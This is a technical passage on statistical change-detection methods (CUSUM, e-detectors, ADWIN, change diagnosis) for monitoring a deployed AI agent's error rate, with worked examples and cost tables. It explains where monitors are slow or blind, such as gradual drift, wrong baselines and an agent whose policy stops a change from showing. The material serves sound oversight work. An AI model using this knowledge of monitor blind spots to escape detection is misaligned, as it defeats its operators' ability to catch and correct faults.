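| 9 | Right | −0.057 | 1.393 |
| 10 | Right | −0.057 | 1.336 |

One error raises the sum about as much as seven correct results lower it, so the sum tends to climb only if the error rate is above 12.4%. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12% and stays there, the sum still tends to fall, so this CUSUM is poor at detecting that change.

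The average run length is at least eᵇ, so a threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 requests before a false alarm. Reaching that threshold from zero would take 23 errors in a row. If results are independent, the actual average for these two error rates is about 1.1 million requests, or 15 years, and a threshold of about 4.6 is enough for 10,000. An operator who sets the threshold with the formula, without running a simulation, gets a monitor that detects changes much more slowly than necessary.

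When both error rates are known and results are independent, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length. In practice, nobody knows the new rate in advance. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two ways to handle this. One estimates the new rate from the data for each possible starting date, and the other averages the evidence over a range of possible new rates. As the limit on false alarms becomes stricter, both come close to the delay of a rule given the new rate. In their general form, both need the whole history of results, but versions that use only a recent window also work.

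### Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

Software for learning from data streams often includes three other detectors. Page–Hinkley compares each result with the running average of all results so far. It adds up xₙ − x̄ₙ − δ, where xₙ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, x̄ₙ is the running average, and δ sets how small a rise to ignore. It raises an alarm when the total is more than λ above its lowest point. While the running average stays at 10%, Page–Hinkley with δ = 0.024 is CUSUM on a different scale, and λ = 19.9 corresponds to a CUSUM threshold of 9.21. But the running average also includes results from after the change, so during a slow decline it rises with the error rate and hides part of the decline. Li found that a calibrated Page–Hinkley detector kept false alarms at the intended level but missed a slight shift towards leniency in a grader.

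The Drift Detection Method (DDM) computes the error rate p since the start and its standard error s, and stores both values from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and reports drift at three. Larger multipliers require stronger evidence. Three standard errors would be a strict cutoff for a single test, but DDM applies it after every result, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Because p averages over all results since the start, new errors also raise it slowly after a long run with few errors.

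ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a bound, it reports a change and drops the older part. The bound depends on the sizes of the parts and on a setting δ, which limits the probability of a false detection at each step. With δ = 0.002 and 200 requests a day, the limit is 0.4 false alarms a day, but the bound is conservative and real rates are usually much lower. None of these three detectors has a setting that directly sets the average run length, so the operator has to measure it on change-free data.

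### Betting against "no change"

A newer family of methods treats monitoring as a game. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each result arrives, bets that it will be an error. The bets must be fair if nothing has changed. For the shop, the gambler's wealth develops as

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ × (1 + λ(xₙ − 0.10)),

where λ is now the size of the bet. If the true error rate is 10%, the average of xₙ − 0.10 is zero and no betting strategy can expect a profit. With λ = 5/9, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a correct result by 0.944. These are the likelihood ratios from CUSUM. After the ten requests in the table, the gambler has $3.59.

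Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler gets rich by luck:

P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. In a fair game, average wealth at stopping can't exceed the initial $1, so at most one gambler in 20 can ever reach $20. An alarm at $20 therefore limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how often the operator looks. Wealth of this kind is an e-process, meaning it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, even one chosen by looking at the data.

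A single gambler is a poor monitor for an agent that runs for years. At an error rate of 10%, the logarithm of its wealth falls by an average of 0.011 per request. If the rate rises to 15% after six months, the gambler needs about 32,000 more requests, or 160 days, just to get back to $1.

E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by sending in a new gambler with a fresh $1 at every observation. If all of them place the same bets, their total wealth is easy to update:

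Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × (1 + λ(xₙ − 0.10)), starting from M₀ = 0.

Raising an alarm when the total reaches b guarantees an average run length of at least b. If nothing has changed, the gamblers' expected total can't exceed the money put in, which is $1 per observation. The total is at least b when the alarm goes off, so the expected number of observations must also be at least b. In the ten-request example, the $10 put in has grown to $21.79, far below a threshold of $10,000.

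The e-detector becomes CUSUM if it counts only the richest gambler's money instead of the total. The richest gambler never has more than the total, so CUSUM can't reach the same threshold earlier, which explains its guarantee of eᵇ. The total, known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, stays closer to the allowed false alarm rate. One error multiplies it by at most 1.5, so with a threshold of 10,000 the average run length is between 10,000 and about 15,000. The shop therefore gets nearly the false alarm rate it wanted without running a simulation, as long as results are independent and the baseline really is 10%. The method of Shin and colleagues also works for graded scores between fixed limits, without assuming how the scores are distributed.

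### Early false alarms

Average run length is a poor guide to when false alarms occur. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that tosses a coin to decide whether to raise an alarm at observation 1 or observation 7. Its average run length is 4, but half of all users get a false alarm at the first observation. If the 7 is changed to 19,999, the average run length rises to 10,000, and half of users still get a false alarm at the first observation.

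E-detectors rule this out. With a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. For the shop, with b = 10,000, this is at most 2% on the first day and 14% in the first week. If the operator decides while watching when to stop, the probability is at most the expected number of observations divided by b.

Ramdas proved the converse, that any alarm rule that satisfies this limit for every way of deciding when to stop watching is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. Satisfying it only for lengths fixed in advance is not enough. In one example with b = 10, a rule satisfies the limit at every fixed time and has an average run length of 11.5, but an early signal shows whether an alarm is near. Someone who watches for five observations when an alarm is near, and for one otherwise, sees a false alarm half the time. The average watch lasts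 three observations, so the limit would allow this only 30% of the time.

Rules that guarantee only an average run length correspond to a wider class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors. This wider class can be useful just after a launch. In an example with an average run length of 100, a rule designed to be especially sensitive at the first observation has a 39% chance of detecting an immediate shift of one standard deviation at that observation, while no rule based on an ordinary e-detector can exceed 9%. However, the sensitive rule has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation instead of 1%, and its worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. An operator who has just installed an update might accept this, but the ordinary e-detector is better for routine monitoring.

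In a second paper, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026), Ramdas asks which changes a monitor can detect while keeping early false alarms within t/b. Essentially, detection requires a countable list of events, each defined on a finite batch of data, such that every change makes at least one event more likely than it ever is in normal operation. If the shop regards any error rate from 8% to 16% as normal, no such event exists for a rise to 15%. Limiting only the average run length can hide this problem, because some rules meet that limit and still appear to detect such changes within two observations.

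### Monitoring text and images

The operator may also want to know whether the agent's answers have changed in ways that nobody thought to grade. A monitor for one chosen feature, such as length, misses other changes, while a general measure of difference is slow to detect each of them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns which differences to track. At each step, it estimates when a change may have begun, trains a classifier to distinguish outputs before that point from those after it, and bets that the next output will resemble the later ones.

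To keep the bet fair, the monitor subtracts the classifier's average score on normal outputs from each new output's score, and the difference is the return on that bet. It estimates the average from a stored set of outputs collected before monitoring began. Training the classifier on the stored set would make the comparison unfair. Because the average is an estimate, the guarantee on the average run length becomes exact only as the stored set grows.

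In simulations with 2,000 change-free streams per setting, 30 stored examples were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target, but 10 were too few when the target was 10,000. These averages cover many stored sets, while an operator has only one, and a few very long runs can raise the average even when many runs are short. For a target of 300, the full distribution of alarm times was also nearly the same with 30 examples as with the exact average known. The evidence for a target of 10,000 is weaker because it consists of averages from simulated data.

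The team tested three ways of describing outputs to the classifier. The first uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. The second uses features that another network extracts from the embeddings. In the third, a language model proposes yes/no questions and answers them for every output. An ensemble averages the first and the third. The comparison monitors used a fixed measure of difference.

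In a test on restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor with yes/no questions reacted fastest, except for a monitor given the true direction of the change, which was only slightly faster. Its questions soon included one about ambiance. A fixed monitor using a written description of the change was slow, apparently because the description translated poorly into embeddings. In bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, the ensemble was fastest and the question-based monitor was second.

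The third experiment used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a model update. The monitors tracked how clinicians edited the drafts. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones, but here the ensemble and the embeddings were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions were slower but more informative. One monitor showed that the share of edits removing unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%, matching what many of the doctors reported.

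These streams were short, with at most 350 outputs after the stored set. The team ran the embedding and feature monitors on review and bird streams that contained no change, but did not run the question-based monitor or the ensemble on them. It argues that false alarms stay limited for the latter two because the language model chooses features only from past data and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. This argument requires the language model to answer the questions consistently, so a silent update to that model is as much of a problem as a silent update to a grader. The question-based monitor's median cost ranged from $1.64 to $13.59 per stream, which is affordable for a daily sample of the shop's conversations but expensive for all of them.

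### Setting the baseline and the threshold

All these guarantees depend on the baseline error rate, which the operator has to estimate. With 1,000 graded results and 10% errors, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the true rate is 11% and the monitor is set to 10%, the average run length of CUSUM with a threshold of 4.6 falls from about 10,000 requests to about 3,000. Estimating the baseline on separate data doesn't remove this problem, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* warns, because a fixed error in the estimate pushes the sum in the same direction at every step.

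Collecting 10,000 results reduces the standard error to 0.3 points. Alternatively, the operator can set the baseline at the top of its plausible range, which is about 12% with 1,000 results. The false alarm guarantee then holds for any true rate up to 12%, but the monitor takes longer to detect a rise to 15%.

A business may also choose a fixed limit on the error rate it will tolerate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses such a limit and needs few human labels. In a test on question answering, the true risk passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the standard monitor did so at about step 530. False alarms stayed below the target of 15%.

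To set the threshold, the operator needs data from a period in which the agent, the tools, the rules and the grader stayed the same. Xie calls this the reference regime. Six months of data contain only three or four separate runs of 10,000 results, too few to measure an average run length. The operator can instead draw thousands of artificial streams from the stored results, run the detector on each and adjust the threshold until the average run length matches the target. Recording the share of alarms in the first week is also worthwhile.

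Drawing results one at a time assumes they are independent. Drawing whole days preserves clusters within a day, such as forty failures from one outage, but not dependence over longer periods. The baseline and the artificial streams should use data from different days. Otherwise the simulation ignores error in the estimated baseline and makes the monitor look better than it is.

A threshold set this way has a weaker guarantee than one from a formula. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes both options for E-valuator, a method that monitors a language model's answer as it develops. The exact threshold of 1/α always limits false alarms if the e-process is valid. The threshold from calibration data gives faster alarms, but its limit holds only with high probability because some calibration samples are unrepresentative. If the operator can tolerate a few extra false alarms, the calibrated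 threshold is usually worth using.

### Several monitors and repeated alarms

Suppose the shop runs five monitors: one for rises in the live error rate, one for falls in it, and one each for the fixed test tasks, the frozen copy and the wording of answers. If each has a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 25%. Giving each a 1% limit keeps that chance to at most 5%, so each e-process raises its alarm at $100 instead of $20.

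For e-detectors with a target of 10,000, the shop can raise an alarm when any of the five reaches 50,000. Their average is then at least 10,000, and an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the set has an average run length of at least 10,000. This holds even if the monitors watch overlapping data. The higher threshold delays detection only modestly because evidence grows multiplicatively after a change, and on the logarithmic scale the threshold rises by just 17%, from 9.21 to 10.82. The shop can also give half of the false-alarm allowance to the monitor it cares about most, which then needs a threshold of only 20,000.

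This method doesn't work for rules that guarantee only an average run length. Suppose two monitors apply the coin rule above to the same coin flip, one raising its alarm at observation 1 on heads and the other on tails. Each has an average run length of 4, but one or the other always raises an alarm at observation 1.

The operator also has to choose a common unit for the false-alarm limit. An average run length of 10,000 observations means 50 days for live requests, but nearly four years for fixed test tasks if the agent completes 50 a week. Ramdas shows that the operator can set an e-detector's limit in samples, time or costs, as long as the unit is fixed in advance.

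After an alarm, the sum goes back to zero, and the operator has to choose a baseline for the next run. If an investigation finds no change, or if the shop has repaired the fault, the old baseline still applies. Each new run has the same average run length, but with a lifetime limit, each restart uses up more of the allowance. The operator can assign 2.5% to the first run, 1.25% to the second and so on, with alarms at $40, $80 and $160. The total then never exceeds 5%, but the monitor becomes slower after every alarm.

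When the shop accepts a change, such as a new return rule, the monitor needs a new baseline. It cannot detect changes during the calibration period that follows. The method of Zhou and colleagues, for example, places no bets while it collects its first observations, and it could treat a change during that time as normal. The fixed test tasks can continue in the meantime.

Setting a new baseline automatically after every alarm is risky because the error rate could rise from 10% to 13%, then 16%, then 20%, with each level becoming the next baseline. ADWIN resets its baseline this way when it drops the older part of its window. At least one monitor should therefore keep a fixed limit that only a person can change.

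## Estimating how long detection will take

The shop can estimate a monitor's delay before installing it. For any rule with an average run length of at least b, Lorden proved in 1971 that the worst-case average delay is at least roughly

ln(b) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the data look after the change. The numerator is the evidence that the rule must collect before raising an alarm. It grows only with the logarithm of b, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds just 2.3 to it. D is the average evidence that one result supplies after the change. If the error rate goes from p₀ to p₁,

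D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

For a rise from 10% to 15%, D is 0.0122, which is also CUSUM's average upward step after the change. With b = 10,000, the formula gives 9.21 / 0.0122, or about 753 requests, which takes 3.8 days at 200 requests a day. For a rise from 10% to 30%, D is 0.154 and detection takes about 60 requests, less than a third of a day.

### How far to trust the formula

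Veeravalli and Banerjee state the bound as an approximation for very long run lengths. At the run lengths operators use, a good detector can be faster than the bound. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated a CUSUM with an average run length of about 500. It detected a rise from 10% to 20% after an average of 43.9 results, while the formula gives 140.

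The formula overstates the delay because it treats every request as a separate chance for a false alarm. When a change is slight, the evidence moves so slowly that 10,000 requests amount to only about 110 separate chances, and ln(110) is 4.7 instead of 9.21. An approximation by Siegmund takes this into account. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it to design factory monitors. Applied to right-or-wrong results with b = 10,000, it gives the last column:

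| Error rate after the change | D | Requests by the formula | Requests for a calibrated CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 753 | 300 |
| 20% | 0.0444 | 207 | 110 |
| 30% | 0.154 | 60 | 40 |

An operator who sets the threshold at ln(10,000) without calibrating it will wait nearly 700 requests for the alarm in the 15% case, so 753 is a realistic figure for that monitor. The formula also helps compare designs, because a larger D shortens the delay by either calculation.

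All these figures are averages. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the delay averaged 43.9, with a standard deviation of 35. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a related bound for an operator who needs a delay that the monitor will rarely exceed. If the shop allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in 90 days and a 5% chance of late detection, it should expect to wait at least about 460 requests to detect a rise to 15%.

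The formula also assumes that results are independent, but forty errors from one outage provide far less evidence than forty unrelated errors. It further assumes that the error rate changes once and then stays constant. Xie argues that streams from language models may need methods for dependent data, and that their behaviour may keep shifting after the change.

A lifetime limit on false alarms adds to the delay. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that under such a limit, the expected delay grows at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector given both distributions in advance. If delay follows ln(t/α) / D, where t is the time of the change and α the lifetime limit, each doubling of t adds only 57 requests in the 15% case. The single gambler's wait of 32,000 requests therefore comes more from its poor design than from the lifetime limit.

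### Getting more evidence per day

Running more tests is the simplest way to shorten the delay. If the shop runs only 40 fixed test tasks a day, collecting the 753 results it needs to detect a rise to 15% takes about 19 days. At that pace, a run length of 10,000 tests covers 250 days. If the shop accepts a false alarm every 50 days, as with live requests, b falls to 2,000 and the delay to about 16 days.

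These figures apply when each test is an independent task. Ten wordings of one refund request provide much less evidence than ten different requests. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

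The operator can test less often while results look normal and more often as evidence of a change builds up. In an example with normally distributed data, a rule of this kind described by Veeravalli and Banerjee used less than half the observations before the change and took at most 10% longer to detect it. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2014) extends the idea to changes of unknown size.

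Recording the type of each error, not just whether the result was right or wrong, also speeds up detection. Suppose 8% of requests produce a wrong amount and 2% skip the balance check, and the skipped checks then rise to 7%. The total error rate goes from 10% to 15%, as before. But if the monitor records the type of error, each request provides 0.039 of evidence instead of 0.0122, and the formula's estimate falls from 753 requests to about 236.

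A richer signal helps only if the monitor's score uses it well. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied monitors that read a language model's answer token by token and should raise an alarm soon after the model starts to make things up. With 33 measurements per token and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were under a third of the total. Counting the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin traces most of the gap to the trained score, which captured only about 22% of the divergence in the measurements. Recalibrating the score could not recover the rest. A better score for single tokens had already cut the delay from 31 tokens to 18, without any memory of earlier tokens.

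### Giving both agents the same tasks

Some requests are hard for any version of the agent, and a day with many of them raises the error rate even if nothing has changed. Running the current agent and the frozen copy on the same tasks removes most of this variation. Suppose both handle the same 200 requests:

| | Frozen copy right | Frozen copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent right | 168 | 2 |
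| Current agent wrong | 12 | 18 |

The current agent makes 30 errors on 200 requests, and the frozen copy makes 20 on the same requests. If the two agents had worked on different requests, this difference of 5 percentage points would have a standard error of 3.3 points and could easily be chance. Because the requests were shared, the operator can ignore the 186 cases in which both agents were right or both were wrong. Only the current agent failed in 12 of the other 14 cases. If the agents were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed in each of those cases, and the current agent would fail in 12 or more of the 14 only about 0.6% of the time.

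Statisticians know this calculation as McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact one-sided version for finding accuracy losses that are too small to show up when one compares averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the gain through the variance of the difference between scores A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The more the agents agree on which tasks are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance. In the example, the standard error falls from 3.3 points to 1.8, a reduction that would otherwise take more than three times as many requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions, but the shop still has to pay to run the frozen copy.

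Pairing also speeds up continuous monitoring. Suppose random variation makes each agent fail alone on 1% of tasks, and a change raises the current agent's rate to 6%. Each pair then supplies 0.059 of evidence, so the formula gives a detection time of about 157 pairs, less than a day's requests. The operator can measure the normal 1% rate by running the frozen copy against itself, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model. The paired stream can't replace the live one because an environment change that harms both agents equally cancels out in the paired comparison.

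### What makes detection slower

Gradual changes supply little evidence at first. Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 15% over 30 days. Halfway through the increase, each request supplies only about a quarter as much evidence as it will at the end, so the total takes about 21 days to reach 9.21, compared with 3.8 days for a sudden change. Detection takes more than five times as long, but the number of additional wrong results only doubles, from about 38 to about 76, because the error rate is only slightly above normal in the early days.

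Late grades delay every alarm by the time they take to arrive. They can also cause false alarms if errors are reported sooner than successes are confirmed. Suppose customers complain about a wrong result after two days, while the shop counts a result as right after 14 days without a complaint. When the number of requests doubles in December, the complaints double 12 days before the confirmed successes do. The apparent error rate then rises from 10% to 18%, although the agent works as well as before. The shop can avoid this by calculating the error rate for each day's requests only after 14 days have passed.

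A monitor can detect a change of unknown size with little extra delay if it covers a range of possible sizes. Banerjee and Veeravalli run one CUSUM for each possible change and raise the threshold just as the shop does when it runs several monitors. For ten possible new error rates and b = 10,000, this makes the formula's delay a quarter longer.

A wrong baseline delays detection much more. Ross and colleagues tested a CUSUM set to detect a rise from 20% to 30% when the real rise was from 10% to 20%. It took 497 results on average to signal the change, about as long as its usual wait for a false alarm, because the new error rate matched the baseline it was set for. Their own method estimates the baseline as results arrive. It took 56 results when the change came after 300 earlier ones and 163 when it came after only 50, compared with 44 for a CUSUM with the correct rates. A newly deployed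 agent is therefore especially hard to monitor.

A change confined to one task type can barely affect the overall error rate. Suppose split refunds make up 1% of requests, or two a day, and their error rate jumps from 10% to 60%. The overall rate rises only to 10.5%. The formula then estimates that detection will take about 67,000 requests, far more than the 10,000 between false alarms, so an alarm from the overall monitor would mean very little. If the shop monitors 20 task types separately, the threshold rises to ln(20 × 10,000) = 12.2, but each split refund adds about 0.75 to the evidence on average. Detection then takes about 16 split refunds, or eight days.

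Test tasks can detect a change faster because the shop doesn't have to wait for split refunds to come in. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) studies monitors that can observe only some streams at a time. Its lower bound on the detection delay depends on the observable group of streams that the change affects most. Spreading 40 daily tests evenly over 20 task types gives two split refunds a day, no more than the live stream provides. An operator who concentrates tests on a task type once its results look suspicious could collect the remaining evidence within a day.

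### How the agent's policy affects the delay

The agent's own actions partly determine how soon a change in the environment becomes visible. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, study this in a model where an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. When these probabilities change, the detection delay is roughly ln(b) / I, where I is the average evidence per step. I replaces D and depends on the agent's policy.

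Their example is a warehouse that holds up to 20 units. In each period, the agent sees the stock and orders more, and then customers buy. At some point the distribution of demand changes. In one setting, the policy that minimises costs under the old demand supplies 2.56 of evidence per period, while the most informative policy supplies 8.45. For b = 10,000, the formula gives detection times of 3.6 and 1.1 periods respectively. The policies differ because the log doesn't show demand beyond the available stock. If five units are in stock, the log looks the same whether customers wanted six or sixteen. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, find that in problems of this kind, always keeping the warehouse full is the fastest way to detect a change.

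The shop's agent can hide changes in a similar way. If it starts passing all parcel questions to a human, it no longer opens the courier's page, so a redesign of that page won't affect its results. A detection delay estimated with last year's policy may therefore be wrong for this year's agent, even though the courier and the detector are the same. The frozen copy avoids this problem because its policy stays fixed.

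Banerjee and colleagues also point out that states and actions are more informative to a monitor than rewards, unless only the rewards change. In the shop, the log of what each tool returned corresponds to the states, and the grades correspond to the rewards. Suppose the courier's redesign raises the share of empty tracking pages from 2% to 50%, but the agent usually recovers by asking the customer, so its error rate rises only from 10% to 15%. By the formula, a monitor of the tool's replies needs about seven lookups to detect the change, while a monitor of the grades needs 753 requests. A shorter return period shows up only in the grades, so a monitor of the tool's replies would miss it.

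Monitoring rewards is still the practical choice when nobody knows the transition probabilities or there are too many states to track, and Chen and colleagues do so in their algorithm.

An agent can also collect evidence on purpose. In Banerjee and colleagues' method, the agent follows the cheap policy while evidence for a change is weak, switches to the informative policy when it is moderate, and adopts the best policy for the new conditions when it is strong. In the setting described above, this agent's total cost was 4,579, compared with 4,980 for an agent that never sought evidence and 4,057 for one that knew when the change happened. The shop should not experiment on customers in this way, but it can send scripted lookups to the courier's page whenever evidence of a change starts to build up.

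### Choosing the run length and the test budget

The operator can choose b, the average run length in tests, and n, the number of tests per day, by adding up the costs that depend on them:

cost per day = c·n + W·n/b + λ·C·(delay/n).

Here c is the cost of one test, W the cost of investigating a false alarm, λ the expected number of harmful changes per day, C the daily cost of an undetected change, and delay the average number of tests before the alarm. Since the delay grows with ln(b) / D, the total is lowest at about

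b = W·D·n² / (λ·C).

Suppose a test costs 10 cents and a false alarm $500. Harmful changes happen twice a year, and each raises the error rate from 10% to 15%. At 200 requests a day, this means ten additional wrong results, which cost the shop $100 each, or $1,000 a day. With Siegmund's approximation for the delay, the yearly costs are:

| Tests a day | Days between false alarms | Delay in days | Tests | False alarms | Late detection | Total |
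|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 4.50 | $1,500 | $4,100 | $9,000 | $14,600 |
| 100 | 112 | 3.15 | $3,700 | $1,600 | $6,300 | $11,600 |
| 200 | 223 | 2.13 | $7,300 | $800 | $4,300 | $12,400 |
| 400 | 447 | 1.34 | $14,600 | $400 | $2,700 | $17,700 |

Of these four budgets, 100 tests a day is the cheapest. The shop doesn't need precise estimates of W and C, because an error of a factor of two in either changes the delay by only about 57 tests. The size of the change matters more, so the operator should base D on the smallest change that would justify an investigation. If grades took a week to arrive, late detection would cost another $14,000 a year, more than the entire $11,600. Fixed test tasks with stored answers avoid that cost.

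Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a fuller cost model by Lorenzen and Vance, which includes the time needed to get results and to find and repair the cause. Their example of a yogurt-bottling line shows why delay should be measured in hours or days rather than samples. Their cheapest design needs 8.7 samples to detect a change and the one that needs the fewest takes 2.9, but both take about 3.1 hours because the cheapest design samples three times as often. Their dollar totals are unreliable. With the published inputs, their formula gives about $18.70 an hour for the cheapest design, not the reported $9.50, so the claimed 43% saving over an earlier design disappears.

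Some errors are too costly to allow even once, such as a refund of $50,000 to the wrong account. No choice of b and n prevents these, because a monitor that checks results can raise an alarm only after some bad results. For such actions, the shop needs a fixed limit or human approval.

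## Deciding whether the agent or the environment changed

An alarm on the live error stream can come from a change in the agent, the environment or the grader. Sequential change diagnosis is the part of statistics that tries to detect a change and name its cause at the same time. A diagnosis rule returns an alarm time T and a cause J from a fixed list. Besides its average run length and detection delay, the operator judges it by its probability of misattribution, which has its own limit β:

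P(J ≠ i | T > ν) ≤ β.

Here i is the true cause and ν is the last observation before the change, so the condition T > ν excludes false alarms. The limit should hold for every cause on the list and every possible change date.

### Rules that name a cause

In 1995, Igor Nikiforov proposed the first rule for both detecting a change and identifying its cause. *An Asymptotic Theory of Joint Sequential Changepoint Detection and Identification* (Tartakovsky, 2021) summarises his approach, which is to minimise the worst-case delay among rules that run for a long time, on average, before raising a false alarm or identifying the wrong cause. Nikiforov's rule checks every possible starting date for the change. It identifies a cause once the data since some date favour that cause by a set margin over both "no change" and every other cause on the list. The number of possible dates keeps growing, so processing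 each new result takes more computation than the last.

Tartakovsky's own rule also works for dependent data and allows a separate limit on the chance of each kind of wrong attribution. The shop could accept a 5% chance of blaming the courier for a change in the agent, but only a 1% chance of blaming the agent for a change at the courier, because that mistake could lead it to roll back a healthy agent. The rule assumes that only one stream can change, and the operator must supply a probability for each possible date of the change.

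A much simpler rule, the min-CuSum, runs one CUSUM for each possible cause, stops when one reaches a threshold h, and names the corresponding cause. Warner and Fellouris (2023) study how often it names the wrong cause in *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum*. With K possible causes, the rule's average run length is at least eʰ/K. For three causes and an average run length of at least 10,000, a threshold of ln(30,000), or about 10.3, is enough.

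Suppose each cause affects its own independent stream. If the agent changes, its CUSUM starts to climb, while those for the environment and the grader keep falling back to zero. The rule names the wrong cause only if one of those two raises a false alarm before the agent's CUSUM reaches the threshold. The time available for such an accident grows in proportion to h, but the false alarm rate shrinks like e⁻ʰ. For high thresholds, the probability of misattribution is therefore at most about

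(K − 1) · (1 + 1/D) · h · e⁻ʰ,

where D is the evidence per result after the change. Warner and Fellouris proved that this holds for every possible date of the change. For a rise from 10% to 15% in one of three streams, it gives about 6%.

If the shop calibrates the threshold by simulation, the threshold is much lower and the formula gives a figure above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A rough calculation is more useful. With three calibrated CUSUMs and one result per request in each stream, detection takes about 390 requests. Together, the three CUSUMs raise one false alarm per 10,000 requests, and two thirds of these come from the wrong streams, so the chance of a false alarm from a wrong stream before detection is about 3%.

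### When the first alarm names the wrong cause

This low figure depends on each cause affecting only one stream, but a stricter grader affects every stream it marks. Suppose the shop runs one CUSUM on the fixed test tasks, one on the frozen copy's results and one on a check of the grader, with the same number of results in each. If a stricter grader raises all three error rates from 10% to 15%, each CUSUM is equally likely to cross its threshold first, so the min-CuSum wrongly attributes the change to the agent or the environment in two cases out of three.

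Whether a wrong CUSUM climbs depends on what the new data resemble. After a change with cause j, the CUSUM for another cause i moves by an average of

D(gⱼ‖f) − D(gⱼ‖gᵢ)

per observation. Here f is the distribution of normal data, gⱼ and gᵢ are the distributions after the two causes, and D(·‖·) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the new data look more like normal data than like the effect of cause i, the difference is negative and the wrong CUSUM stays low. If they look more like the effect of cause i, the wrong CUSUM climbs too, though more slowly than the right one.

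The shop can reduce such mistakes by running a separate CUSUM for each cause, each using all the streams. The grader's CUSUM then adds up evidence from three streams and rises by about 0.037 per round of results, compared with 0.012 for the agent's. If only the agent has changed, the grader's CUSUM tends to fall, because the two unchanged streams are evidence against a change in the grader.

Mistakes remain common when causes overlap. In their paper on the Adaptive Matrix CuSum, Warner and Fellouris simulated two streams that could change separately or together, with an average run length of 100 observations. The min-CuSum's worst-case probability of misattribution was a little over 20%, compared with close to 100% for an older rule, the Matrix CuSum.

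The Matrix CuSum also keeps a CUSUM for every pair of causes, and data from before the change distort these comparisons. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, one cause raises it to 15%, and another raises it to 30%. Normal results look more like the smaller change, so each normal request adds an average of 0.105 to the evidence for the smaller change over the larger one. After 50 days, this adds up to about 1,050. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, each request subtracts an average of 0.072, so the comparison keeps favoring the wrong cause for another 73 days. Nikiforov's rule has a similar weakness because it can choose a starting date before the real change.

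The Adaptive Matrix CuSum deletes a cause's comparisons with the other causes whenever its own CUSUM returns to zero. In the simulations, it did at least as well as the min-CuSum. An operator who looks for the cause by hand can likewise compare causes using only data from after the estimated start of the change.

### Treating the environment change as a nuisance

An operator who only wants to know whether the agent has changed can treat changes in the environment as nuisance changes, which alter the data but should not raise an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) develops a test for this problem. Its example is a motor bearing whose vibrations change when the bearing fails, which is critical, but also when the motor's load changes, which is harmless.

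The model has four distributions: f for normal data, fₙ after the nuisance change alone, g after the critical change alone, and gₙ after both. They correspond to the four combinations of old and new agent with old and new tasks. For each possible date k of the critical change, the test compares the best explanation that includes a critical change with the best one that does not:

Λ(k, t) = max(∏ g, ∏ gₙ) / maxⱼ(∏ f before j × ∏ fₙ from j on).

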